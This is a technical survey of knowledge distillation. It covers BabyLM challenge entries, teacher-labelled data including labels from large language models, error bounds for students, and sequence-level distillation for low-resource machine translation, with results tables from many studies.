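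Allen-Zhu and Li reject the explanation based on variance. Their ten networks had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, yet averaging them added about five points. But the variance formula concerns predictions, not accuracy, and networks with equal accuracy can be wrong about different images. Their own account also includes a source of variance, since chance determines which features a network learns. Their stronger argument is that averaging hardly changed accuracy on artificial data without multiple features. So how much averaging helps depends on the data, and their evidence comes from images.

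### The BabyLM challenge

In the BabyLM challenge, which started in 2023, researchers train language models on about as many words as a child might hear or read. Timiryasov and Tastet estimate that a typical 13-year-old has heard or read fewer than 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the two main tracks, "strict-small" with 10 million words and "strict" with 100 million. The text is mostly transcribed speech, subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopaedia articles.

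The main test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The organisers added a supplement with other kinds of sentence pairs. EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way, and SuperGLUE measures language understanding after further training on each task.

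The BabyLM Challenge's rules generally require teachers to be trained on the same text as the student. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the first round allowed helper models only if they had trained on the BabyLM text. The organisers sorted the entries by method and found that distillation often worked well. Curriculum learning, which presents easier text first, mostly brought no consistent improvement.

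### Baby Llama

Timiryasov and Tastet trained Baby Llama, their entry in the first round, on the averaged outputs of two larger teachers with different designs, a LLaMA and a GPT-2. They also trained the same small model without teachers and tested the teachers' averaged outputs directly. The table gives unweighted means over the 12 BLiMP categories and the five in the supplement.

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP | Supplement |
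|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on labels | 58 million | 70.3 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA teacher | 360 million | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2 teacher | 705 million | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| Average of the teachers | both | 71.8 | 58.8 |
| Baby Llama | 58 million | 74.0 | 59.5 |

On BLiMP, the small model trained on labels did about as well as the teachers, so its smaller size had little effect. Training on the teachers' outputs added 3.7 points. On the supplement, the label-trained model scored about five points below the teachers, and distillation closed that gap.

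Baby Llama also beat the average of its teachers on BLiMP by 2.2 points. Averaging can't explain this part of the gain, because a perfect copy of the average would score 71.8. Nearly all of the difference came from irregular word forms, quantifiers, and subject-verb agreement. The student may have gained from the extra regularisation of refitting, or this may just have been a good run. Timiryasov and Tastet report only one run, and they didn't have the resources to search the training settings systematically.

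They also tried four and six teachers, but the student did best with two, even though averaging the four small GPT-2 models had clearly helped. They concluded that the gains from averaging and from distillation don't add together.

### Teachers the same size as the student

Baby Llama's teachers were larger than the student, differed from each other in design and may have been badly tuned. Tastet and Timiryasov (2024) removed these complications in *BabyLlama-2* by giving the student and both teachers the same 345-million-parameter design and training them on the same 9.5 million words with the same settings. They ran the whole experiment twice for their entry. The table gives percentage scores on four tests and their average.

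| Model | BLiMP | Supplement | EWoK | SuperGLUE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, run 1 | 73.2 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Its teachers | 71.9 and 72.1 | 61.8 and 62.9 | 50.6 and 50.1 | 61.2 and 69.5 | 61.3 and 63.6 |
| Student, run 2 | 71.8 | 63.4 | 51.5 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Its teachers | 70.9 and 70.5 | 62.9 and 62.4 | 50.4 and 51.1 | 67.6 and 68.4 | 62.9 and 63.1 |
| Best model from the search | 72.2 | 60.7 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 62.9 |

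The student is no smaller than its teachers, so its advantage cannot come from compression. Tastet and Timiryasov also trained a 16-million-parameter model and the 345-million-parameter model on random samples of 1 to 100 million words of this kind of text, and the larger model had the lower loss at every sample size.

However, the students' averages were only 0.4 and 1.1 points above those of their better teachers. In the first run, one teacher scored slightly higher than the student on SuperGLUE, while the other scored eight points lower, which accounts for much of the student's lead over that teacher. All the EWoK scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so neither the teachers nor the students learned much about the world from 9.5 million words.

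The loss on held-out text is a more reliable measure because it varied much less between runs. Students of two teachers had a clearly lower loss than the teachers, and students of three had a slightly lower loss than students of two. The variance formula predicts this small benefit from a third teacher. But training on ten times as much text reduced the loss far more than distillation did.

To check whether the teachers were badly tuned, Tastet and Timiryasov trained another 265 models without distillation, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, weight decay, dropout and other settings. This took 26 days on a graphics processor. Some of these models did noticeably better than the teachers. But when they were retrained with the same settings and different starting weights, they did significantly worse than the original teachers, which suggests the search had mostly found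 lucky starting weights. None of the settings tried reduced the loss as much as distillation from two teachers, so poor tuning is not a good explanation for the gain.

This leaves averaging and refitting as possible causes. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to train a student with one same-size teacher, and they don't report doing so. They say the exact origin of the gain is unclear.

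### One teacher or two

Shi, Matusevych and Nissim (2024), in *Choosy Babies Need One Coach*, compared one teacher with two in Baby Llama's set-up. They suspected that averaging two teachers could give the student conflicting signals. They also trained most of their students with a reversed KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises a student for giving probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. The student therefore concentrates on the teacher's most likely words.

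They concluded that one teacher often matches or beats two under the reversed loss, but their overall scores are inconclusive. In six pairs of students that differed only in the number of teachers, two teachers did better in four pairs, by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and one teacher did better in the other two, by 0.5 and 2.7. With the standard loss, students with two teachers scored 2.7 points lower on the 2023 text and 3.5 higher on the 2024 text. Swings this large make it impossible to detect a real difference of about a point, roughly what BabyLlama-2 gained.

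Better evidence that one same-size teacher is enough to help comes from much larger datasets. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), the teacher and student shared a 1.7-billion-parameter design, each trained on 50 billion tokens, and differed only in random seed. Distillation improved the student's accuracy on later tasks by 1.5%.

Nair, Hancharova and colleagues (2024), in *BabyLM Challenge*, used small teachers to train larger students. Starting from a retrained Baby Llama, they trained a series of models with 58, 95 and 360 million parameters. Each model above the smallest size learned from three earlier ones. BLiMP scores rose only from 68.7 to 70.1 across the series, and EWoK scores stayed at 50. They did not train the larger models on labels alone, so the 1.4-point BLiMP gain could come from size, distillation or both.

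In *Teaching Tiny Minds*, Yam and Paek (2024) distilled smaller teachers than Baby Llama's into a student with 44 million parameters. The student performed about as well as Baby Llama and took about 70% less time to train.

### Students that learn from each other

The student can't start training until the teachers finish. Mutual learning avoids this wait by training several students together, each on the labels and on the current outputs of the others. Iyer (2024), in *When Babies Teach Babies*, tested this with four students of 28 to 60 million parameters, giving more weight to the outputs of the more useful students. The table gives the best student's BLiMP score for each method after training on ten million words.

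| Method | Teacher | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 125 million parameters, on labels | None | 49.6 |
| Distillation from the larger model | Yes | 47.7 |
| Mutual learning, equal weights | None | 47.4 |
| Mutual learning, learned weights | None | 51.6 |
| Distillation within a single network | None | 51.7 |

Iyer concluded that methods without a teacher can match or beat those with one, but the differences between methods are probably noise. Every score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the organisers' retrained Baby Llama scored 69.8 on the same test. Iyer's models trained for only 150 steps and had apparently learned almost no grammar, so the smaller models could learn little from the larger one. A useful comparison would have required longer training.

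### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The strongest entries in later rounds mostly relied on other methods. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 strict-small winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words were hidden as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with ordinary next-word prediction. The 2025 round also added a track for models that learn by interacting with a teacher (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *BabyLM Turns 3*).

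In September 2026, the entry described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) led the public strict-small ranking with an overall score of 42.25. The best entry from another team scored 41.80. The leading entry relied mainly on compact rewordings of the text and on training that hid more of the nearby clues. It also kept the model's predictions on ordinary inputs from changing as training continued, which resembles distilling from an earlier version of the same model.

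The BabyLM rules may now discourage ensembles of teachers. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) says that if entrants distil from an outside model's probabilities, the words that model was trained on count towards the student's limit. The 2026 strict-small track allows 100 million words of training in total, including repeats. Baby Llama and its two teachers together made 16 passes over the text, or about 160 million words, which would exceed the limit if the organisers counted the teachers' training.

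In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) repeated the Baby Llama recipe on ten million words of the 2026 BabyLM text and on ten million words of the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They trained the same 58-million-parameter student with and without teachers, a control missing from several earlier studies. The table shows how many points distillation from LLaMA and GPT-2 teachers added. COMPS tests whether a model knows the properties of things. In Entity Tracking, the model reads about objects being moved and picks the description of where they end up. Guessing scores 20% on this task.

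| Text | BLiMP | Supplement | EWoK | COMPS | Entity Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | +1.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −8.3 |
| *Britannica* | +1.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +11.0 |

Distillation raised the BLiMP score by nearly two points on both texts and again with 37 million words, so the gain is probably real, though only half as large as in the original Baby Llama experiment. On BabyLM text, the distilled student scored 71.8, against 70.3 for the best teacher and 69.9 for the student trained on labels. But the gain is limited to this kind of test, as distillation on BabyLM text raised the average of the first four columns by only 0.2 points.

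The Entity Tracking results are harder to interpret. On BabyLM text, distillation lowered the score from 23.1 to 14.8, which is below chance. On *Britannica*, it raised the score from 26.1 to 37.1, while the averaged teachers scored 25.2. The student also beat the averaged teachers when Vaira and colleagues repeated the experiment with another random seed, but with 37 million words the teachers were slightly ahead. Neither large effect is a reliable sign of what distillation does, because scores on this test also changed considerably with the seed for models trained without distillation.

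Vaira and colleagues set α to 0.5, which should weight the labels and the teachers equally. But their code averages the label loss over the 128 tokens in each passage and sums the teacher loss. This makes the teacher loss about 128 times heavier than intended, so the student learned almost entirely from the teachers. If the original Baby Llama code does the same, the labels had very little influence there too.

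Distillation also made training much slower. With ten million words, training the student on one graphics processor took 4 to 6 hours with distillation and less than an hour without it. Training the two teachers took another 4 to 6.5 hours.

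## Labelling extra examples with the teacher

The BabyLM students mostly trained on the same text as their teachers. For many other tasks, labels are scarce but unlabelled inputs are plentiful. A company with 300 labelled emails may have another 30,000 without labels. It can train a teacher on the 300, use the teacher to label the rest, and train the student on all of them.

With that many emails, irrelevant words almost never correlate with the labels by chance, so the student has far fewer false patterns to overfit. But if the teacher wrongly relies on a word, its labels make that word look like real evidence in every email that contains it, and more emails only reinforce the mistake. The method therefore usually helps only if the teacher predicts better than a student trained on the 300 labels would.

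### Three sources of error

Bucila and colleagues already used unlabelled data to compress ensembles in 2006. Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Double Descent*, used a single, very large network as the teacher. Past the peak of double descent, such a network can fit every label and still predict better than any small one. They proved that the student's error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the sum of three quantities:

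| Quantity | What it measures | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Student estimation error | How much the result depends on which unlabelled inputs the student happened to get | The student's capacity and the number m of teacher-labelled inputs; it shrinks as 1/√m |
| Student approximation error | How far the best student of this design falls short of reproducing the teacher's labels | The student's design and how complicated the teacher's labels are |
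| Teacher error | How far the teacher's outputs are from the true probabilities, or from a sharpened version of them | The teacher only |

Going from 300 inputs to 30,000 cuts the estimation error by a factor of ten. Training on real labels has a similar estimation error for the same number of inputs, but no teacher error. If the estimation error is, for example, 0.30 with 300 real labels and 0.03 with 30,000 teacher labels, the bound is lower for the teacher's labels when the teacher error is below 0.27.

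"Sharpened" means that the most likely class stays on top and its lead over the others doesn't shrink. The most extreme sharpening gives that class a probability of 1, so if an email has a 0.7 probability of being a complaint, the hard label "complaint" counts as no error. The opposite hard label counts as an error of 2, because it is off by 1 for each of the two classes. A teacher that gives the less likely label to 10% of emails therefore has a teacher error of 0.2 and would pass the test above, but at 14% the error would be 0.28 and the teacher would fail.

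The bound requires the unlabelled inputs to come from the same distribution as the cases the student will face in use, and the teacher must not have trained on them.

### Small students trained on teacher-labelled images

Cotter and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST. They trained networks with random, fixed first layers on 1,991 labelled digits. The largest network, with 10,000 features, then labelled another 5,895 digits for training the students. Students with up to about 4,000 features made fewer errors than models of the same size trained on the 1,991 original labels.

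The advantage ended there because students also have a double-descent peak, at about one feature per example. The extra digits moved this peak from roughly 2,000 features, for models trained on the original labels, to roughly 5,900 for the students.

In a simulation, a teacher with 10,000 features was trained on only 250 labelled examples, then labelled 25,000 new ones. Each example had 50 measurements, and the two classes overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 24% of the time. Students trained on the teacher's labels again clearly beat models of the same size trained on the 250 original labels. This is the closest the study comes to testing a very small dataset, and the data are artificial.

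The larger experiments used ordinary deep networks. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The last two columns show whether small students beat same-size networks trained on the teacher's original labelled images.

| Dataset | Labelled images for the teacher | Teacher-labelled images for the students | Hard labels from the teacher | Soft labels from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 72,526 | 531,862 | Yes | Yes |
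| ImageNet | 256,233 | 1,024,934 | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16,500 | 33,500 | No clear gain | Only the smallest |

On CIFAR-10, test error kept falling as the label-trained networks grew, so they did not overfit badly at any size and the extra images had little overfitting to reduce. The students also had only twice as many images as the teacher, compared with four times as many on ImageNet and seven times as many on SVHN. When the researchers gave 10% or 20% of the teacher's images wrong labels, overfitting became a problem and the soft-label students gained clearly, but the gain from hard labels was still doubtful.

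Most of these results come from single runs. Five repeats on CIFAR-10 gave much the same curve.

### Why hard labels are enough here

The variance argument for soft labels compares them with the labels in a dataset, which are random draws, but a teacher's hard labels are not random. Of the 20 emails that each have a 0.7 probability of being a complaint, people would label about 14 as complaints, while a good teacher would label all 20 that way. Labelling them all as complaints is right for a student that only has to choose a class, but the student will be overconfident because its training data doesn't show that 30% of such emails are not complaints.

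Hard labels also contain less information per example. But some of the thousands of fresh inputs will lie close to the class boundary on either side, and together they locate it well, so the number of examples can make up for the missing detail. Lanzillotta and colleagues found hard targets much less useful on small training sets, but their students trained on images that the teacher had memorised, whereas the teacher's top class for a fresh image is new information.

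Soft labels still did better than hard ones in all four of the larger experiments by Cotter and colleagues, two of which used ImageNet with different network designs. The researchers had expected the largest teachers to give nearly hard labels on new images, because these networks had memorised their training sets. But beyond a certain size, larger teachers were no more confident on new images. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities should therefore use them instead of hard labels.

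The teacher's accuracy mattered more than the quality of its probabilities. On ImageNet, the researchers' largest teacher produced better students than two smaller teachers with more reliable probabilities, and its hard labels worked better than the smaller teachers' soft ones. Menon et al. and Cho and Hariharan had found that a less accurate teacher can be better, but their students trained on the teacher's own training images, where a large network's overconfidence is most harmful.

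### Pretraining and unlabelled text

In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this method on text classification with few labels. They pretrained small versions of BERT on books and Wikipedia, then trained them to match a teacher's probabilities on unlabelled text similar to the task's. The teacher was a BERT-Large with 340 million parameters, fine-tuned on the labelled examples, and the students had between 4 and 110 million.

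The smallest labelled set in "Well-Read Students Learn Better" was RTE, with about 2,500 pairs of texts. To train the students, the teacher labelled 1.3 million other sentence pairs. The 4-million-parameter student scored more than five points higher than it did when pretrained and then fine-tuned only on the original labels. The 110-million-parameter student matched the teacher, which no other method achieved at any size.

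The extra text seems to have mattered. In a separate experiment, Turc and colleagues distilled a six-layer student using only the inputs of the labelled set. It scored 65.3 on RTE, compared with 64.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the average gain over six tasks was half a point. The two experiments used different students and teachers, so the comparison is rough.

Pretraining mattered as much as the teacher. On RTE, students that started from random weights and trained on the teacher's outputs scored on average 8% lower than pretrained students that never had a teacher. On Amazon book reviews, where the teacher could label 8 million reviews that matched the task, the distilled students scored 3% higher. A student without pretraining has to learn the language from the teacher-labelled text, and the 1.3 million sentence pairs used for RTE were not enough.

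Pretraining and distillation also taught the student different things. When the researchers used the same sentence pairs for both, distillation still added 2.2% on average. On the book reviews, a pretrained student with 11 million parameters matched the teacher after 5 million reviews, while a student without pretraining needed 110 million parameters and all 8 million reviews.

*Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) describes the same recipe for images: pretrain a large network without labels, fine-tune it on a few labelled images, and distil it using unlabelled ones. Larger networks helped more when there were fewer labels, the reverse of what the usual account of overfitting predicts.

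### Large pretrained models as labellers

Developers can now adapt a much stronger pretrained model to their task and use it as the teacher. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt, Label, Distill*, tested this on six object-detection datasets, where a model must find and name the objects in an image. They kept about 5% of the labels, or roughly 500 images or fewer unless a rare class required more. They fine-tuned SAM 3, a large pretrained image model, on these images and had it label the rest. They then trained the students, which were small, fast detectors, on both the original and the SAM 3 labels. The table gives average precision out of 100 for the largest student.

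| Dataset | Student on the 5% of labels | Student with the teacher's labels added | Teacher | Student on all the real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste sorting | 30.8 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Aerial photographs | 12.5 | 18.5 | 27.1 | 20.3 |
| Floating waste | 36.4 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 50.3 |
| Fruitjes (industrial) | 60.4 | 68.1 | 64.0 | 69.9 |
| Pigs | 60.8 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 72.6 |
| X-rays | 73.0 | 69.8 | 67.5 | 77.1 |

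The student gained most where the teacher was furthest ahead of a label-trained student. On X-rays, the teacher was 5.5 points behind the label-trained student, and its labels made the student 3.2 points worse. Comparing the teacher with the label-trained student before distilling is the same check that applied to the Food dataset of Lanzillotta and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues also labelled the extra images with a detector trained only on the 5% of labels. This raised the students' average score by 1.5 to 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 to 6.1 when SAM 3 did the labelling. The extra images alone therefore explain a quarter to a third of the gain, and most of the rest came from what SAM 3 had learned elsewhere. That knowledge was useful only after fine-tuning. On waste sorting, the smallest student scored 37.9 with labels from the detector, 32.7 with labels from SAM 3 before fine-tuning,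 and 48.9 with labels from SAM 3 after fine-tuning.

*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes a case where the extra images mattered more than the teacher. Small networks learned to recognise dividing cells in tissue images, and retraining them on unlabelled images from the target setting brought the largest gain. For one student, 75% to 96% of that gain came without the large teacher, which added at most 0.019 to an F1 score of about 0.8. For a second student, the teacher added 0.030. The study concerns robustness to different scanners, so the students may have needed to see the new kind of image more than they needed better labels.

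### Language models as labellers

In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) used GPT-4o to sort news articles in Slovenian, Croatian, Greek and Catalan into 17 topics. GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Labelling 29,000 articles took six hours and cost about €230. The researchers then fine-tuned XLM-R on the labels and tested it on 1,129 articles that people had labelled.

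With 1,000 teacher-labelled articles, the student was only about four points behind GPT-4o. The gains levelled off at about 15,000 articles, where the two were less than a point apart. The published student scored 0.746 against the teacher's 0.731, but it was the best of several runs. The unlabelled text didn't have to be in the target language. A student trained on 5,000 Croatian articles scored 0.733 on Slovenian ones, compared with 0.736 for a student trained on Slovenian. However, XLM-R had seen all four languages in pretraining, which might not be the case for a truly low-resource language.

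Kuzman and Ljubešić had no student trained on human labels to compare with, but Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*. They trained four language models, already pretrained on security text, to spot tweets about specific cyber threats. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 11,451 tweets for less than a dollar, and experts labelled 1,497. The table gives the students' F1 scores on 400 other tweets, averaged over five runs.

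| Student | 1,497 Llama labels | 11,451 Llama labels | 1,497 human labels | Human labels and all Llama labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 92.4 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 93.2 |
| CySecBERT | 92.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| SecRoBERTa | 90.2 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 94.5 |

Training on nearly eight times as many Llama labels raised the scores by one to two points, but every student still scored higher with human labels. Adding the Llama labels to the human ones lowered the score for three of the four students. Llama itself scored 92.3 on a sample of the human-labelled tweets, so students trained on 1,497 human labels were already better than it was. With only 50 or 100 human labels, Llama's labels would probably have helped, but Kurniawan and colleagues didn't test sets that small. The human labels were also unusually clean, because the researchers dropped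 every tweet on which their two experts disagreed.

A student can also perform much worse than its teacher. *Auto-Features* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recognise features in car adverts, using 122,772 labels from a larger language model. The student's F1 score against human labels was 55.2, compared with 70.2 for the teacher. The training labels came from only 814 adverts, about 150 from each, so the student saw much less variety than their number suggests.

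### Errors that more labels cannot remove

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a student's error into two parts:

student's error ≈ KL(truth ‖ teacher's labels) + KL(teacher's labels ‖ student)

Adding teacher-labelled text brings the student closer to the teacher's labels but doesn't correct the errors in them, so the student's accuracy levels off early. In one experiment, RoBERTa reached 96.3% accuracy on product categories when fine-tuned on human labels, 92.7% on labels from a 7-billion-parameter language model and 66.1% on labels from a 3-billion-parameter one. On film reviews, an easier task, all three versions scored within a percentage point of one another.

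Performance fell most on rare classes. On political manifestos, training on the larger model's labels lowered the student's accuracy by 12 points and its macro F1 by 19 points. The students' predictions also became less consistent. When the researchers repeated the training five times, 82% of the predictions on manifestos stayed the same with human labels, but only 30% did with labels from the larger model.

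Whether a student repeats its teacher's errors depends on how those errors are distributed. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, analysed a teacher that gives wrong hard labels to a fixed share of each class. They used the model of Das and Sanghavi, in which an example's correctly labelled neighbours can outweigh its own wrong label. If the share is low enough, the student gets every example right. As the share approaches one half, the student repeats all the teacher's errors, and above one half it gets every example wrong.

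Real teachers' errors are rarely scattered this evenly. If a language model labels every sarcastic complaint as praise, similar complaints are mislabelled too, so the student has no correct labels nearby to offset the errors. Lu and Smith found that the language model and its student failed on the same rare classes.

One remedy is to find and replace the doubtful labels. Lu and Smith prompted the language model several times with different examples and used a human label wherever its answers differed. This raised accuracy on manifestos from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% reached with human labels throughout, but it needs extra human labels and several times the computing. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) describes a less demanding method, in which the language model lists several possible labels and the student learns to choose among them. On three tasks, the list contained the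 right answer 14 to 27 percentage points more often than a single label was right.

Larger models are not always more reliable labellers, particularly in languages with little training text. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports that language models were poor at labelling hate speech in Bangla, and that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models also gave convincing reasons for wrong labels, so a developer can't rely on their explanations to find the errors.

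### When the unlabelled inputs are of a different kind

Turc and colleagues tested distillation with unlabelled text that doesn't match the task. They distilled a book-review classifier using 1.7 million texts from one source at a time: book reviews, film reviews, reviews of electronics, or Wikipedia. The less the text resembled book reviews, the worse the students did. With Wikipedia, a student that started from random weights was 1.8% less accurate than the same model trained on the 50,000 real labels. Pretrained students lost less accuracy. After a final round of fine-tuning on the real labels, they were about 1.5% more accurate than pretrained students that had no teacher.

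Theory suggests that even badly matched inputs can be useful if the developer keeps the teacher. Dang and colleagues studied a ridge regression whose training data are no longer available. A student trains only on the teacher's predictions for fresh inputs, and the final prediction mixes the two models:

final prediction = (1 − w) · teacher's prediction + w · student's prediction

Let R be the teacher's mean squared error, S the student's, and C the average product of the two models' errors. The best weight and the resulting error are

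best w = (R − C) / (R + S − 2C)

error = R − (R − C)² / (R + S − 2C)

Suppose R is 1.0, S is 1.2 and C is 0.9. The student is worse than its teacher, but the best mixture gives it a weight of 0.25 and lowers the error to 0.975. If C is 1.05 instead, the best weight is −0.5, which moves the prediction away from the student's, and the error is still 0.975.

They proved that, for large datasets, the best mixture beats the teacher for almost every choice of the two models' penalties, even when the fresh inputs are random noise. The main exception is a teacher with the best possible penalty on data that varies equally in every direction, because the mixture then has nothing to correct.

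The student alone has no such guarantee. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels corrupted, the researchers trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network. With a penalty of 0.01, the student was more accurate than the teacher (57.3% against 54.0%), and the mixture reached 57.4%. With a penalty of 0.1, the student was less accurate than the teacher (47.3% against 57.7%), and the mixture reached 59.0%. But the mixture requires running both models for every prediction, so it is impractical if the teacher is too slow or too large to use.

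When both models had the same fixed penalty, the mixture's error could rise as the number of unlabelled inputs grew.

Choosing w also takes real labels. Dang and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same inputs, teacher and student. In the first, the true answers are the teacher's predictions plus noise, and the best w is 0. In the second, they are the student's predictions plus noise, and the best w is 1. No number of unlabelled inputs can distinguish the two cases, but a small separate set of labelled examples can. A developer with 300 labelled emails would have to keep some out of the teacher's training set for this purpose, because the teacher would look far more accurate than it is on emails it has memorised.

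## Teacher-written training text for low-resource languages

Most teachers in the labelling experiments assigned classes to existing texts. Translation needs a whole sentence as the answer, and even unlabelled text may be scarce in a low-resource language. In these cases, developers can have the teacher write the answers for the training set, or both the inputs and the answers.

### Training on the teacher's translations

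Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the method for translation. Ordinary distillation goes word by word. At each position in a human translation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next word, so it still trains on sentences that people wrote. Sequence-level distillation replaces those sentences:

1. Train a teacher on human translations.
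2. Have the teacher translate the source sentences again, and keep its most probable translation of each.
3. Train the student on the new pairs in the ordinary way.

There are too many possible translations of a sentence for the student to match the teacher's probability for each one, so sequence-level distillation trains it on a single translation. Developers find this translation with beam search, which extends a few promising partial translations one word at a time. In Kim and Rush's Thai-to-English experiments, the chosen translation held only 2.3% of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, sequence-level distillation did better than word-by-word distillation on 4 million English–German sentence pairs, and about as well on 90,000 Thai–English pairs.

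The teacher's translations are more consistent than human ones because human translators choose different words. If seven German translators in ten would write *Auto* for "car" and three would write *Wagen*, human translations mix the two words with no rule that the student can learn. A teacher using beam search picks *Auto* nearly every time. This makes the data easier to learn from, but the student rarely sees *Wagen*.

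Gordon and Duh (2019), in *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared a teacher's English translations of German TED talks with human ones, using a dataset with about 2.9 million English words. The teacher's translations used 44,000 different words, compared with 51,000 in the human translations. A small student trained on the teacher's translations had a perplexity of 2.2 on its training text, compared with 4.9 for one trained on the human translations.

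The common explanation for the student's gain is that a small model lacks the capacity to fit messy human text. Gordon and Duh tested this with a teacher of 9 million parameters and a student of 1.4 million. If the student lacked capacity, a mixture of human and teacher translations should have been harder for it to fit than the teacher's translations alone. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over three runs.

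| Training text | Small student | Small student without dropout | Student of the teacher's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 26.8 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| Teacher's translations | 27.7 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Both | 27.7 | 27.8 | 32.5 |

The small student handled the mixture without trouble. With both kinds of text it no longer needed dropout, so the teacher's translations seem to have regularised it. The mixture improved the small student by 0.9 and the student of the teacher's size by 0.8. Gordon and Duh conclude that the new translations work as extra data, which brings the student closer to the rule the teacher has learned. They tested only one dataset, using recurrent networks.

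Distilled students still memorise training data, however. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared students with models of the same size trained on the human translations, using 12 to 48 million pairs. The students translated better, but they were 57% more prone to a kind of memorisation in which a model produces the full training translation after reading three quarters of the source sentence or less. One completed "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" before reading the Polish word for football. The students also got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often, although this varied a lot between languages.

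The students copied some of the teacher's faults but corrected others, and they translated better than the teacher on badly translated training pairs. Fine-tuning the teacher on its best examples for 200 steps before it wrote the translations cut the students' repetition by more than half. Memorisation could be worse for most low-resource languages, whose datasets are hundreds of times smaller than these.

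### A brittle method in eight languages

*Too Brittle To Touch* (2022) tests sequence-level distillation on eight languages with 7,000 to 3 million sentence pairs each. Bribri and Wixarica are indigenous languages of the Americas, and the other six are languages of India. The researchers translated into each language from Spanish, Hindi or English. For each language, they trained one transformer from scratch and fine-tuned mT5-small, a pretrained multilingual model. The better model became the teacher and translated up to 500,000 new source sentences as training data for a smaller student.

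The table gives BLEU scores for distillation and for quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights at lower precision (here 8 bits instead of 32) and needs no further training.

| Language | Sentence pairs | Transformer from scratch | Fine-tuned mT5 | Distilled student | Quantised mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribri | 7,000 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Wixarica | 8,000 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
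| Mundari | 10,000 | 0.1 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| Gondi | 26,000 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Assamese | 140,000 | 0.8 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Odia | 1 million | 23.7 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Punjabi | 2.4 million | 38.4 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Gujarati | 3 million | 35.9 | 35.7 | 29.8 | 28.4 |

In the four smallest languages, the quantised model stayed within a point of the original, while the student ranged from 2.1 points below its teacher to 2.3 above. The student's gains are also doubtful. BLEU rose for Bribri and Mundari, but chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference translation, fell from 19.3 to 13.2 for Bribri and from 33.7 to 32.7 for Mundari. The quantised Bribri model kept its chrF score.

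In three of the four larger languages, distillation lost less than quantisation did. Quantisation was steadier mainly because it left the researchers with nothing to choose. Distillation needed several choices, and each affected the result:

- **Amount of text.** Going from 100,000 teacher-written translations to 500,000 helped every language they tested, but it barely helped Bribri and Gondi. The teachers for these languages were weak, so the extra text was probably noisy.
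- **Student design.** A student with a design that suited Gondi and Odia did far worse on Assamese, and a new random seed did not fix it.
- **Training settings.** One set of settings worked for Gujarati, Bribri and Assamese, but with it the Gondi student learned nothing. Quadrupling the batch size solved the problem.
- **Teacher's confidence.** The researchers measured how widely each teacher spread its probability over possible next words. mT5 was much more certain than the transformer even where the two translated about equally well, and transformers trained on more data were more certain than those trained on less.

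The languages with similar amounts of data needed different settings, so a developer would have to tune each one separately. Tuning requires held-out sentence pairs and computing time, and small language communities often lack both.

Quantisation worked this well only on the pretrained mT5. Quantising the transformer trained from scratch on Odia lowered its score from 23.7 to 8.4. Quantised models were about three times smaller than the originals and distilled ones up to eight times smaller, so a phone with little memory may still need a distilled model.

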